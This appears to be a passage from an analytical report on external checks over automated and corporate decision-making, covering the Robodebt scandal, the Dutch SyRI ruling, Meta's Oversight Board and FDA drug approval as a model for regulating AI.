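Carney's criticism eventually had some effect through an article he published after leaving the tribunal. In 2018 a tribunal member relied on it in another ruling against averaging, and Human Services finally referred a case to Social Services. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft that arrived in August 2018, the firm advised that averaging employers' annual figures was not a lawful way to determine benefits. The department never had the draft finalised and didn't act on it.

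Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took two recipients' cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, brought by Masterton, government lawyers warned in March that averaging could not establish her debt. The department could have defended the method and obtained a ruling, but it recalculated her debt as zero in the hope that the case would end.

That might have worked again, but the government's lawyers also suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser. In September 2019 he advised that averaged pay data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the same period. The government then settled the second case, Amato, in a settlement that included a court declaration that the averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement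 was final, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaging alone.

The government abandoned the method without a contested judgment. It had received similar legal advice a year earlier and left it in draft. The main difference in 2019 seems to have been that a court was about to rule publicly, and the ruling would be hard to limit to one person.

### Refunds, compensation and reform

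Recipients began a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then agreed to repay 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion in debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

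On the day the trial was due to start in November 2020, the government settled the class action for 112 million dollars in compensation on top of the refunds. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million dollars to settle a further claim, subject to court approval. These payments can't repair all of the harm; news reports had linked the scheme to a young man's suicide as early as the summer of 2016–17.

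The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. The Australian Government, which counted 56, accepted all of them at least in principle. Several address the tribunal's weakness directly. The Commission recommended that the departments have a system for bringing significant rulings to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier decisions that matter for social security law or policy. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that departments be required to record their reasons for leaving legal advice in draft. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024.

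The Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with business rules and algorithms open to independent experts, and a body to "monitor and audit" the systems. It did not recommend giving that body a veto. These measures would make a future Robodebt easier to discover, but stopping it would still depend on the government or a court. The independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for such a framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026).

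She was responding to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. One was Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development when he was social services minister and later became prime minister. According to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, the investigators found that he had not acted corruptly and attributed his failure to see that official advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

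### The Dutch judgment on SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let the Dutch social affairs ministry combine personal data held by the tax office, benefit agencies, municipalities and other public bodies. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, education, debts and health insurance. A processor replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model, which gave points for each indicator of possible fraud. Ministry analysts then examined the people who scored above a threshold and reported those they thought worth investigating. A report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

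In March 2018 a coalition that included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, Privacy First and an association representing psychotherapists and their patients sued to stop the SyRI system. Two writers joined as individuals, and the country's largest trade union federation intervened in support. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) dismissed the two writers' claims because they couldn't show that SyRI had processed their data. This was hard to show because the law didn't require anyone to tell them. Dutch law allows interest groups to sue on behalf of the people they represent, so the case went ahead without the two writers.

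On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the use of the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court did agree with the government that fraud was a serious problem and that the state should use new technology against it.

The judges had very little information about SyRI. The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court couldn't check how the inspectorate had validated the model or how the "simple decision tree" the state described was developed. The claimants said SyRI used deep learning, and the state denied it. The court accepted the ministers' statements to parliament as a working assumption because it couldn't test them. It also couldn't determine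 whether the model was biased against poorer people or immigrants. The state had confirmed that it used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

The Hague court counted the secrecy of the model against the state, though a court could easily have decided that the claimants had failed to prove their case. The judges could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate without insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it. The state therefore had to justify the intrusion, since it had the evidence.

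The court also criticised the lack of any independent review before a project began. Each participating agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and nobody outside assessed the combined data. A national steering group advised the minister on each project, but its advice wasn't binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The judges' objection to non-binding advice comes close to requiring that the reviewer have a veto, though they didn't say so.

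The court's order made the section of the law and the detailed rules that governed SyRI non-binding for the organisations that had sued and the people they represented. It left the general rules on data sharing in place. The court refused to order all the collected data destroyed. It also refused to make the state reveal its risk models, because another legal procedure was available for that.

The government didn't appeal. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), a letter to the lower house of parliament, the state secretary for social affairs wrote that the government would accept no new SyRI requests. She added that no projects were running, that none had been requested for some time, and that the tool had not proved itself. Only five projects had started since the legislation took effect. Privacy First, a claimant with an interest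 in the lawsuit's success, says that Rotterdam and other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the case.

The judgment therefore ended a system that few agencies still wanted, which makes it weaker evidence than it first appears. A government might fight much harder for software that saved it money or that thousands of staff relied on. The state secretary also planned a replacement. By May 2020 the claimants were writing to the cabinet about a separate bill on data sharing by partnerships of organisations (Platform Burgerrechten, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2020). Parliament passed that bill in 2024.

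### Waiting for a claimant

Courts are usually the veto bodies best insulated from government pressure. An Australian federal judge serves until 70, so a government can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by declining to renew the judge's term, as it could with Carney. But a judge can't rule until somebody sues, and people with a Robodebt had little information they could use to challenge it. The notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, and many people never received a notice because the department wrote to old addresses.

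By 27 January 2017, Australia's online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people. The government later refunded about 381,000 people. The two groups differ slightly, but a block in early 2017 would probably have spared most of those who ended up paying. Instead the scheme ran for another 34 months. The Dutch judgment also came late, six years after the SyRI legislation took effect and nearly two years after the claimants sued.

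Bringing a lawsuit is also expensive. The Hague court ordered the state to pay the winning side 3,250.51 euros in costs. That is unlikely to cover much of the work in a case this size, so it helps if charities, unions or legal aid services pay the rest. Australia's Royal Commission wanted the government to consider this public role of legal aid services when it next reviewed their funding.

### Records that a court can review

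A judge who receives a case still needs evidence of how the system works. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposed that organisations keep records of the whole process, from commissioning a system and choosing its data to individual decisions and their effects. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which judges look at how officials reached a decision as well as at the result. With such records, both an individual decision and the process behind it should be open to review.

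This approach suits Robodebt better than a demand for explainable software would. The algorithm divided a year's pay by 26, which is easy to explain. An explanation of the software would not have revealed the damaging facts, which were in the legal advice, the 2014 error analysis and the edits to the cabinet proposal. Cobbe and colleagues wrote more generally that problems often begin outside the model, in the purposes and assumptions of the people who use it, and warned that too much information, or the wrong kind, can hide what matters.

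Good records aren't enough if the organisation can withhold them, as Human Services could with its error analysis and the Dutch inspectorate could with its risk model. The Royal Commission got further than the Ombudsman partly because it could demand evidence. It issued 380 notices for information and documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. But the Commission could only advise, and it began work almost three years after the scheme had ended. A court that reviews an automated system, or that has to approve an order against an AI model, needs similar access while the system is still running. Otherwise it must be willing to rule against an organisation that won't share its evidence, as the court in The Hague did.

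Outsiders can give a court some of the information it lacks. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, submitted a brief to the Dutch court on the threat that SyRI posed to poor people's rights (ASIL, 2020), but he couldn't tell the judges what was in the model either.

### Can single rulings check a whole system?

Defenders of tribunals and courts can reply that a ruling in one case can affect others. Someone can appeal to a higher court, whose judgment then binds officials in later cases. Other people in the same position can learn from published rulings that they can win, and collective lawsuits let an organisation bring a case that no individual could. On this view, Australia had the right kind of veto but had disabled the mechanisms that would have extended it beyond individual cases.

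Carney's unpublished rulings had almost no effect on Robodebt, while his published article led to a request for legal advice. The prospect of a Federal Court judgment then changed the government's position within months. In its 2021 class action judgment, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court said the government could have prevented the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them.

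But publication and a right of appeal might not have been enough. By early 2017 newspapers had published many stories about false debts, and the government responded by attacking its critics. A right of appeal is also of little use if neither side wants to appeal, and here the recipients had won and the department preferred to accept its losses without publicity. Even in the Federal Court, the department ended Masterton's challenge by reducing her debt to zero.

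Collective lawsuits partly solve this, because an agency can't easily settle with an organisation that is challenging the rules themselves. That is how the Dutch organisations got a ruling on the whole of SyRI, which the two individual authors could not. The Australian class action is weaker evidence. It helped recover a great deal of money, but it can't have stopped the scheme, because it began on the day the government gave up income averaging.

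If every tribunal ruling bound the whole system, a single mistaken member could halt a national programme that was working properly, and with thousands of rulings a year from many members, some will be wrong. A more cautious rule would give the department a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, either to apply the tribunal's reasoning to everyone in the same position or to appeal in public. The rule would also need to stop the department from ending the case by cancelling the one debt in dispute. If Australia had had this rule in March 2017, Human Services would have had until the middle of that year to defend averaging before a higher body or stop using it.

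## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds the Oversight Board, an outside panel that can order it to restore a post it removed or take down one it left up. No law required Meta to do this. The board took its first cases in late 2020, and Meta agreed in advance to obey its rulings unless doing so would break the law.

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the idea of an oversight board in 2018, when public trust in the company was low. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a five-year review from December 2025, describes the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, the hate speech on Facebook during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, and widespread complaints that the company was removing legitimate speech under vague rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that the company shouldn't make so many important decisions about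 speech and safety alone.

A company can also benefit when someone else takes the blame for a decision that will anger people either way. In 2021 Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the Capitol riot, then asked the Board whether to keep him off its platforms. The Board upheld the suspension but told the company to choose a definite penalty itself. Facebook changed the suspension to a two-year ban.

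### Who appoints and pays the members

Meta pays the Board's members indirectly, through a trust from which it can't take money back. The trust funds a separate company that signs the members' contracts and employs the staff. Under the June 2025 version of the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta selects three to six individual trustees and one corporate trustee. The individual trustees automatically become managers of the company that runs the Board.

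Facebook picked a small group of initial members, who helped to choose others (Facebook, *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, 2019). Now a committee of the Board interviews candidates and the whole Board votes on them. The managers then have 30 days to appoint or reject anyone who wins a majority. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and the managers automatically renew anyone who wants to stay and has done the work in their contract. Members are therefore better protected than Terry Carney was on the Australian tribunal, where the government could decline to reappoint him.

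The managers can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a decision about content. During the public consultation, people worried that Facebook would hold the power of removal. According to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), the final charter gave that power to the trust instead. The bylaws also require the individual trustees to consent to a removal, but they are the same people as the individual managers, so their consent is not an independent check.

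### From a removed post to a ruling

Users who disagree with Meta's decision about a Facebook, Instagram or Threads post they published or reported can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals. The bylaws exclude private messages, WhatsApp, Marketplace listings and spam, along with decisions about copyright or legal obligations. Meta can also refer cases to the Board.

A committee of Board members selects cases by majority vote, looking for ones that are important or would set a useful precedent. Each standard case goes to a panel of five members, normally chosen at random, with at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The Board keeps the panelists' names secret for their safety. The whole Board sees the draft ruling, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

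Meta supplies the post, its history and the company's reasons for its decision. The panel can ask for more information, but Meta may refuse on several grounds, including its own judgement that the panel doesn't reasonably need it.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| User appeals to the Board after Meta's final decision | 15 days |
| Board selects the case | 90 days |
| Board rules, counted from when it publishes the selection | 90 days (a target) |
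| Meta carries out the ruling | 7 days |
| Meta responds publicly to any recommendations | 60 days from publication |

A user could therefore wait 202 days to have a post restored even if everyone met their deadlines. An expedited case must finish within 30 days, and the Board said in 2023 that some might take only two days. But Meta must request or consent to the faster procedure, so a user can't insist on it.

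One of the Board's first cases concerned a mistake by software. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed nipples. An automated system removed the picture for nudity, although the rules made an exception for health awareness. The user appealed, and on 1 December the Board announced that it would hear the case. Facebook admitted the mistake and restored the post later that month.

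Facebook also asked the Board to drop the case, arguing that there was nothing left to dispute. Human Services had tried something similar in Australia when it reduced Masterton's Robodebt to zero in the hope of ending her lawsuit. The Board refused Facebook's request, and on 28 January 2021 it formally overturned the removal. Because it kept the case, the Board could explain publicly what had gone wrong and recommend better detection of text in images, so that the software would recognise posts about cancer. According to the Board, Meta made changes that better protect such posts.

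The ruling bound Facebook only on the post itself. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, and it acts on them if it decides it has the technical capacity. Everything the Board says about the rules or the software is a recommendation, which Meta must answer but may reject. The Board therefore has an external veto over Meta's decisions on individual posts, but only an advisory role in overseeing the system that handles billions of them.

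### How many cases it decides

Users submitted 193,137 cases to the Board in the last quarter of 2022, according to the Board's figures in Fortune's *Meta's Oversight Board promises to make faster Facebook and Instagram moderation decisions* (2023). At that point the Board had published 35 decisions. By December 2025 it had published more than 200, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. That total is about one-thousandth of the number of cases submitted in that single quarter.

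In December 2025, Platformer complained that the Board took disappointingly few cases and sometimes needed most of a year to decide one. The pace may have picked up a little since then. By September 2026, the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* listed case numbers up to 47 for the year, although one ruling can cover several numbers.

The Board overturns Meta more often than it agrees with it, but the share of decisions overturned is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong. The Board chooses its cases, and it has a short procedure for those in which Meta has already admitted a mistake. On 1 September 2026, it used that procedure in *Graphic Videos From Iran* for two videos that Meta had removed from Instagram although the users were trying to raise awareness. Meta sometimes restores a post simply because the Board has chosen the case. By February 2023, Meta had reversed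 its original decision in 80 of the cases before the Board, more than twice the number of cases the Board had published.

Meta says on its fact page that it has carried out every ruling. The figures for recommendations are harder to interpret. The Board's five-year review says that Meta had implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's homepage (Oversight Board, 2024), which still showed older figures in September 2026, lists 60 percent of more than 250 as "implemented or in progress". *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says that Meta had responded to 326 by the end of 2025.

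An appendix to that report, also by Meta, gives the status of 30 recommendations about enforcement that the company was tracking in the second half of 2025. Seven were complete, 13 were in progress, nine were long-term work, and Meta planned no further updates on the remaining one. These figures don't give an overall success rate, since Meta had presumably finished with many earlier recommendations. Both Meta and the Board have an interest in a high success rate, and a board can raise its rate by recommending things the company already wants to do.

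### What the Board could not rule on

The Board can order Meta to keep a post up, remove it or put a warning screen over it, but it can't change how many people Meta's ranking software shows the post to. This is a very large gap for a body that is supposed to check an algorithmic platform. A user whose posts suddenly reach nobody has no removal to appeal. If the software promotes a harmful post to millions of people, the Board can order Meta to delete the post but can only advise on the software.

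Meta's cross-check programme gives politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra human review before Meta removes their posts. In October 2021, the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme, even though the Board had just ruled on the suspension of one of Facebook's most prominent users. Meta then asked the Board for a non-binding policy advisory opinion. The Board found that the programme disadvantaged ordinary users, and later credited Meta with addressing the bias.

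Meta made its largest change to moderation since the Board's creation without involving the Board. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened the rules on hate speech about immigrants and LGBT people. Meta also stopped looking for many kinds of violations and relied on users to report them. A Board co-chair said the changes came as a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

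The Board had four hate speech cases open at the time. It delayed them to question Meta about the new rules, as Board member Paolo Carozza explained in Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily". But it couldn't use cases to review Meta's decision to end fact-checking, because that decision didn't produce the kind of appeals it hears. It could have written an advisory opinion on it only if Meta had asked for one.

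Meta did ask for the Board's advice in November 2025, but on expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts, beyond the United States. The Board's opinion in March 2026 advised against launching the notes, or at least urged great caution, in repressive states, war zones and countries approaching major elections. The Board also doubted that the notes could be Meta's main defence against misinformation, partly because they appear slowly and few users see them. Jahangir (2026) pointed out in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that the Board did not tell Meta to stop. By September, Meta was planning a test in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board again warned of the risks, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026).

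Meta gains a good deal from choosing which questions to put to the Board, as do the officials who write the budget proposals in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The Board could advise on where to expand the replacement for fact-checking, but Meta never asked it whether to end fact-checking in the United States.

In October 2026 the co-chairs had to resort to a public statement after Meta removed accounts of the "No Kings" protest movement shortly before the US midterm elections and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his country's election. The Oversight Board (2026) asked why cross-check hadn't protected the No Kings accounts. It also complained that Meta still didn't publish a measure of how well its election work performed, which the Board had called for after Brazil's 2022 election. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight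 board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

### Money and scope

Meta gave the Oversight Board's trust $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, which the Board said the trust could spend only on the Board's work. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, planned more cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases, and the staff expected layoffs. One option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) linked the news to Meta's wider cuts to moderation and its growing reliance on AI for that work.

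On 28 May the Board announced more funding from Meta. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the contribution would secure the Board's work through 2028 and that Meta would continue to refer difficult cases. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* gave the amount, which is about five months' funding at the rate Meta had promised in 2024. The Verge's *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* noted that this didn't necessarily change the plan to stop afterwards.

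So the Board is well insulated in each case but depends on Meta for its future. Meta can't dismiss members or take back their pay for ruling against it, but it can look at several years of rulings before deciding whether to fund more. Under the bylaws, Meta will use the trust's reports to determine future funding. Members who believe in the Board therefore have a reason to avoid provoking Meta too far, even though their own jobs aren't at risk. There is no clear sign that this has softened the Board's rulings, and it issued its statement on the elections after the cuts. But if members had quietly passed over an awkward case, outsiders would struggle to find out.

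Meta has only partial control over the Board's scope. It needs the managers' consent to amend the part of the bylaws that sets out its own commitments, and two-thirds of the Board must also agree if the change would take away a power Meta has already granted. However, the Board cannot give itself jurisdiction over a new kind of decision.

The Board published its first ruling on an account ban only in June 2026, nearly six years after it began work, although losing an account usually matters more to a user than losing a post. Meta chose the case, which concerned an Instagram account that had 70,000 followers and had been used to threaten a journalist. The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta's process as opaque and inconsistent. Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* reports that the Board received more than 750 public comments, many from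 people who had lost accounts with no explanation or chance to appeal. The Board recommended that Meta let users explain themselves in writing and tell them when AI had penalised them. The case was a pilot, but the Board said it would take more such cases.

Some critics think the Board does harm by making Meta look accountable. In February 2025 the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which represents more than 250 organisations, urged all the Board's members to resign. It argued that Meta had abandoned any pretence of oversight and that leaving would put more pressure on the company than staying. The Ombudsman's mistaken report on Robodebt made the Australian government look accountable in this way. The comparison is limited, because the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's calculations, while the Board publicly criticised Meta's changes. A mass resignation would also have deprived users of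 the only outside body whose rulings Meta had promised to obey.

### Whether the advice changed policy

The co-chairs answered that they would examine the new policies, issue binding decisions and make recommendations that Meta had to address publicly. They argued more persuasively that some earlier recommendations had already changed how Meta treats millions of people.

During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta was removing posts with a slogan that can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". The Board argued that protesters were using it as political rhetoric, and Meta agreed to allow it in that context. Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29 percent across the same set of pages, groups and accounts. The Board also objected to Meta's treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. After Meta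 adopted most of its advice, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent.

These are the Board's own before-and-after comparisons. Protests and wars also affect how often people use such words, so the policy change may not explain the whole increase. It very likely explains some of it, since Meta had been deleting these posts.

Meta also changed its system for removing posts. It keeps banks of forbidden images and automatically deletes any copy that appears, so one reviewer's mistake can remove thousands of posts, as happened with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. After the Board ruled on that case, Meta set up a team to manage the banks and a way to detect sudden rises in mistaken removals. Meta also began to offer many first-time offenders a short lesson instead of a penalty. In the three months from January 2025, nearly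 3 million users started the lesson, and more than 80 percent of those on Facebook finished it.

None of these changes depended directly on the veto, since Meta could have rejected every one, just as it could have ignored a consultant's report. The veto probably helped make the advice harder to ignore, because each case began with a real person's post and ended with a public ruling that Meta had to carry out. But the Board seems to have had the most success where Meta had to give up little to follow its advice. It had much less success on fact-checking, where Zuckerberg had already made up his mind.

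This is a general weakness of a veto that a decision-maker creates over its own decisions. The company keeps the veto for as long as the benefit to its reputation, or the embarrassment of abolishing it, outweighs the burden of obeying. The same question applies to safety bodies set up by AI companies, such as OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust. Other social media companies don't seem to have found the arrangement attractive. By the Board's own account, its founders hoped that these companies would join or build something similar, and none has.

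### A European alternative

Users in the European Union have another route that doesn't depend on a platform's goodwill, because the Digital Services Act lets them take disputes to certified bodies outside the courts. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where it could review the content, it overturned about three-quarters of the platforms' decisions.

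It handles far more disputes than the Oversight Board, but its decisions aren't binding. Platforms have to engage with them but can decline to follow them, as netzpolitik.org explained in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. Platforms can also withhold the evidence. Up to March 2026, Meta supplied the necessary content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. When a platform sends nothing, the user wins automatically, but Meta can still leave the account suspended.

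## Drug approval and proposals for an FDA for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a company from selling a new drug if the company provides too little evidence. Researchers have probably studied this approval requirement more than any other, and it is the usual model for people who want a regulator to approve AI systems before their release. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) and *Certified Safe* (2024) both propose such a regulator, and both draw on a poisoning in 1937.

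### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. It checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, about a third of them children. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine, but could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

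The law that Congress passed in 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But they did not need the FDA's explicit approval, because an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended its review, up to a limit of 180 days.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. While she held up the application, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Her veto kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but the company didn't need approval to give the drug to doctors as an experiment. Tutt reports that it had already handed out tens of thousands of doses this way. *Certified Safe* attributes 17 abnormal births in the US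 to thalidomide.

Congress closed both gaps in 1962. The FDA gained control over human trials, and it no longer lost its veto if it missed the review deadline. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

### From first trial to approval

A company now begins with laboratory and animal studies and then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. The trial can still start without explicit approval if the FDA doesn't put it on hold within 30 days. Human trials normally have three phases, from small studies of safety and dose to comparisons involving thousands of patients, and together they can take as long as a decade. The company then submits all its results and cannot sell the drug unless the FDA approves it. FDA staff usually take six to ten months to decide.

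The company has to prove its case because it has the drug, the data and the prospect of profit. If the FDA had to prove harm instead, it would often have to wait until patients had been hurt. The Dutch court that ruled on SyRI similarly put the burden of proof on the state, but only after the system had been running for years, whereas a drug company faces that burden from the start.

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, usually because the company abandons them after poor results, without a formal refusal from the FDA. As with presidential vetoes, counting refusals would miss most of the effect of the FDA's power.

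### Why reviewers fear one mistake more

An essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, divides the FDA's critics into those who think it approves drugs too readily and those who think it rejects them too readily. It concedes that there is no obvious way to decide who is right.

A drug reviewer is likely to worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one. Doctors can identify the patients whom a bad drug injured, and Congress can summon the official who approved it. A patient who dies while a good drug is under review looks like any other patient who died of the disease, so nobody can tell whom the drug would have saved.

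In the earlier worked example, society's expected gain from a system with a chance p of failing was 30 − 100p, so a perfect regulator would block anything with p above 0.3. If the reviewer gets three times as much blame for harm as credit for benefits, the reviewer will act as if the gain were 30 − 300p and block anything with p above 0.1. Protecting the reviewer from the industry does not reduce this bias, because it comes from the public and the press.

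Patients can push for faster access to drugs if they know which ones they are waiting for. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the next few years the agency created quicker routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. But people rarely campaign for a drug that a company never developed because the trials would have cost too much.

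### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure that loss. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The law wasn't necessarily to blame, so Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without it. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. For the later years, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than appeared, and he attributed the whole gap to the law.

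Fewer drugs might still have been good for patients if the missing ones were useless. To test this, Peltzman compared demand for new drugs when they first appeared with demand after doctors had experience of them. If advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand should have dropped as they learned. He found that, under the law, patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. The net loss equaled a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases, and it remained when he used experts' ratings of the drugs instead of changes in demand. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, put his estimate at $300–400 million a year.

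His equation is based on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and the equation explains that drop by changes in the market. Some of the same causes, or others he left out, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, could have kept the number down afterwards. The size of the drop also depends on which years are compared. Another Cato Institute article compares an average of 50 new drugs a year from 1955 to 1960 with 17 a year after the law, which leaves out the low years just before the law passed.

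Peltzman's comparison with Britain is more convincing. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of 54 percent relative to Britain. His equation implies a fall of 66 percent for 1966–71. He thought the comparison with Britain understated the damage, because British companies also sold in America and would have dropped some drugs that couldn't win approval there. By either estimate, the law seems to have greatly reduced the number of new drugs.

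The value of the missing drugs is much less certain. Peltzman's method depends on doctors learning from experience which drugs work, but many patients get better without treatment, which is why researchers run controlled trials. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years. Peltzman's article also left out safety, which he covered in a longer study, so the 5 to 10 percent figure doesn't include any benefit from preventing another thalidomide.

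Delay can do further harm. Mulligan (2022) argued in *Peltzman Revisited* that people who can't get an approved treatment may turn to harmful remedies outside the FDA's control. He found that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. But the companies still had to test those vaccines on tens of thousands of people first, so the case shows the value of a faster veto but provides little evidence about removing the veto.

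### Fees, deadlines and safety

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which the agency used to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted targets of 12 months for reviewing a standard application and six months for a priority one. Congress cut the standard target to 10 months in 1997, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes.

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines*. If the FDA misses a review deadline, the drug still stays off the market, so the deadlines were a way to speed up reviews without formally weakening the veto.

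Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and the medical researchers Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker studied whether the extra speed was safe, using the approval times of every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the last weeks before them. Drugs that the FDA approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the FDA's most serious warning label, compared with drugs it approved at other times.

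Companies rarely withdraw drugs, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to almost 28. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. Time pressure, which may have led some reviewers to approve drugs they would otherwise have examined further, is a likelier explanation for the higher risk than the difficulty of the applications. If difficult applications took longest and caused more problems anyway, drugs approved after the deadline should be at least as risky, and those were in the comparison group.

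Even so, the faster reviews may have been worth it. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the fee system had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if the fees were to blame for every drug submitted in the same period and later withdrawn for safety reasons, they put the loss at about 56,000 years. Their estimate doesn't conflict with Carpenter's, because a deadline can cause avoidable mistakes and still do more good than harm. Together, the two estimates suggest that hiring reviewers was a better part of the fee system than imposing deadlines on them.

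### Do the fees amount to capture?

Fees now pay for slightly more than half of the FDA's work on the safety of medical products, $2.4 billion out of $4.6 billion in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. Drug companies therefore help fund their reviewer, as factories in Gujarat did when each paid its own pollution auditor. But a drug company can't choose its reviewer, and it pays the application fee, now more than $4 million, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so no single company can punish the agency for a refusal by taking its money elsewhere.

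The industry as a whole has more influence, because the fee law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates its targets with the companies before each renewal. The FDA would lose half of this budget if the talks collapsed, so it has a reason to promise faster reviews. The evidence on deadlines fits that account, although an FDA funded entirely by taxpayers would probably make similar mistakes if Congress gave it the same deadlines. In an earlier study, from 2003, Carpenter and others found that review times depended more on how many staff the FDA had than on who paid for them.

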